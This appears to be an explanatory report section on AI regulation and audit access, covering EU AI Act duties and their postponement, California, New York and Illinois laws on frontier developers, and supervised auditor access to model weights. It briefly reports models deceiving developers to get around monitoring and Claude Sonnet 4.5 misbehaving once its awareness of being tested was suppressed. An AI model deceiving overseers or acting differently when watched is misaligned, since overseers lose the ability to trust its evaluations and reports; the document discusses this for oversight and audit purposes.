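The EU AI Act makes parts of continued care a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that score credit or screen job applicants. It requires these systems to log events automatically so that what happened can be traced. Providers must also monitor how their systems perform in use and report serious incidents. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a provider must show, in an assessment before release, that a system meets the requirements. The provider must have the system assessed again if a later change that the first assessment did not foresee affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

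The Act also requires human oversight. Those who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system, and they must remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The experiments with doctors suggest that this will be hard. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, so a provider that adds heatmaps to a medical system has not necessarily enabled oversight. Tests in which overseers caught deliberately wrong advice would be better evidence.

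These duties do not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the December date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the same law expands the enforcement role of the European Commission's AI Office.

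The postponement leaves the status of Article 86 unclear. The article is separate from the main requirements for high-risk systems, but it covers only systems the Act classifies as high-risk. A person who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore have to rely on the GDPR.

The Act does not require providers to explain a network's internal mechanism. An independent body that has to assess a system may demand the trained model and its parameters, but only after exhausting all other reasonable means. National authorities may demand source code under similar conditions. Without the parameters, the code would reveal little about a particular decision.

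### State laws on the largest models

Three US states regulate the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

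Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. An auditor may be able to check whether a company followed what it published, instead of relying on the company's word.

These laws mainly require policies, reports and audits, and do not specifically require evidence from a model's weights or activations. A developer could publish a detailed framework, follow it and report incidents on time without knowing why its model behaves as it does.

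One provision of SB 53 may still encourage developers to look inside their models. An incident can be reportable if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To decide whether a false statement was deception or an error, the developer may need to know what the model represented when it wrote it. The developer can look for clues in translated activations and test them by replaying the incident with altered evidence.

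SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. The public therefore knows that information was removed but depends on the state to examine it.

### Outside access to a model's internals

Developers hold the weights and usually decide which internal findings to publish. Even an honest company will tend to publish its clearest results. Anthropic disclosed how often its attribution graphs failed to give satisfying insight, but outsiders could not have worked out that rate from the cases it published.

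Access to a model's internals can also reverse the result of a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its recognition that it was being tested, but an auditor who could only send it messages would have seen no misbehaviour. Access also matters after an incident. METR's investigators, for example, could not replay the main model's decisions in the attack on Hugging Face.

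Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Details of a probe could help people evade it. Logs contain users' conversations, and activations may also be sensitive, because a natural language autoencoder can turn them into descriptions of what a user wrote.

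These risks depend on the type of access.

| Access | What an outsider can do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The public service | Measure errors and change inputs | Little beyond ordinary use |
| Supervised work on the developer's computers | Replay decisions, read activations, test interventions and check probes | Leaks of user data or trade secrets |
| A copy of the weights | All of this, plus retraining without supervision | Theft and misuse of the model |

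Supervised access gives an auditor most of the evidence they need while the weights stay at the company. The auditor can bring their own tests and run them under observation, and the company can withhold users' names. This arrangement costs more than reading a report, and the auditor needs people who understand the methods. Smaller developers may find it hard to spare staff and computing time.

An auditor who works on a company's computers also has to know that the model there is the one the public used. The company could record a cryptographic hash of each version at release, which is a short code calculated from the model's file that would almost certainly change if even one weight did. The auditor could later recalculate the hash and compare the model's answers with those in the service's logs.

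The GDPR already entitles data protection authorities to all the information they need for their work and binds their staff to professional secrecy, as the European Court of Justice notes. The Court applied the same combination of access and confidentiality to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet*. Lawmakers could give AI auditors similar rights and duties, with stricter security for the weights of powerful models.

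A company can keep its weights secret and still let auditors publish their conclusions. If it can veto publication, an auditor may learn that the company's explanation is wrong while customers and courts continue to rely on it. Auditors could remove technical details that would help an attacker and still publish what they tested, what access the company refused and whether the tests supported its explanation. A regulator could then require the company to answer for any discrepancy.
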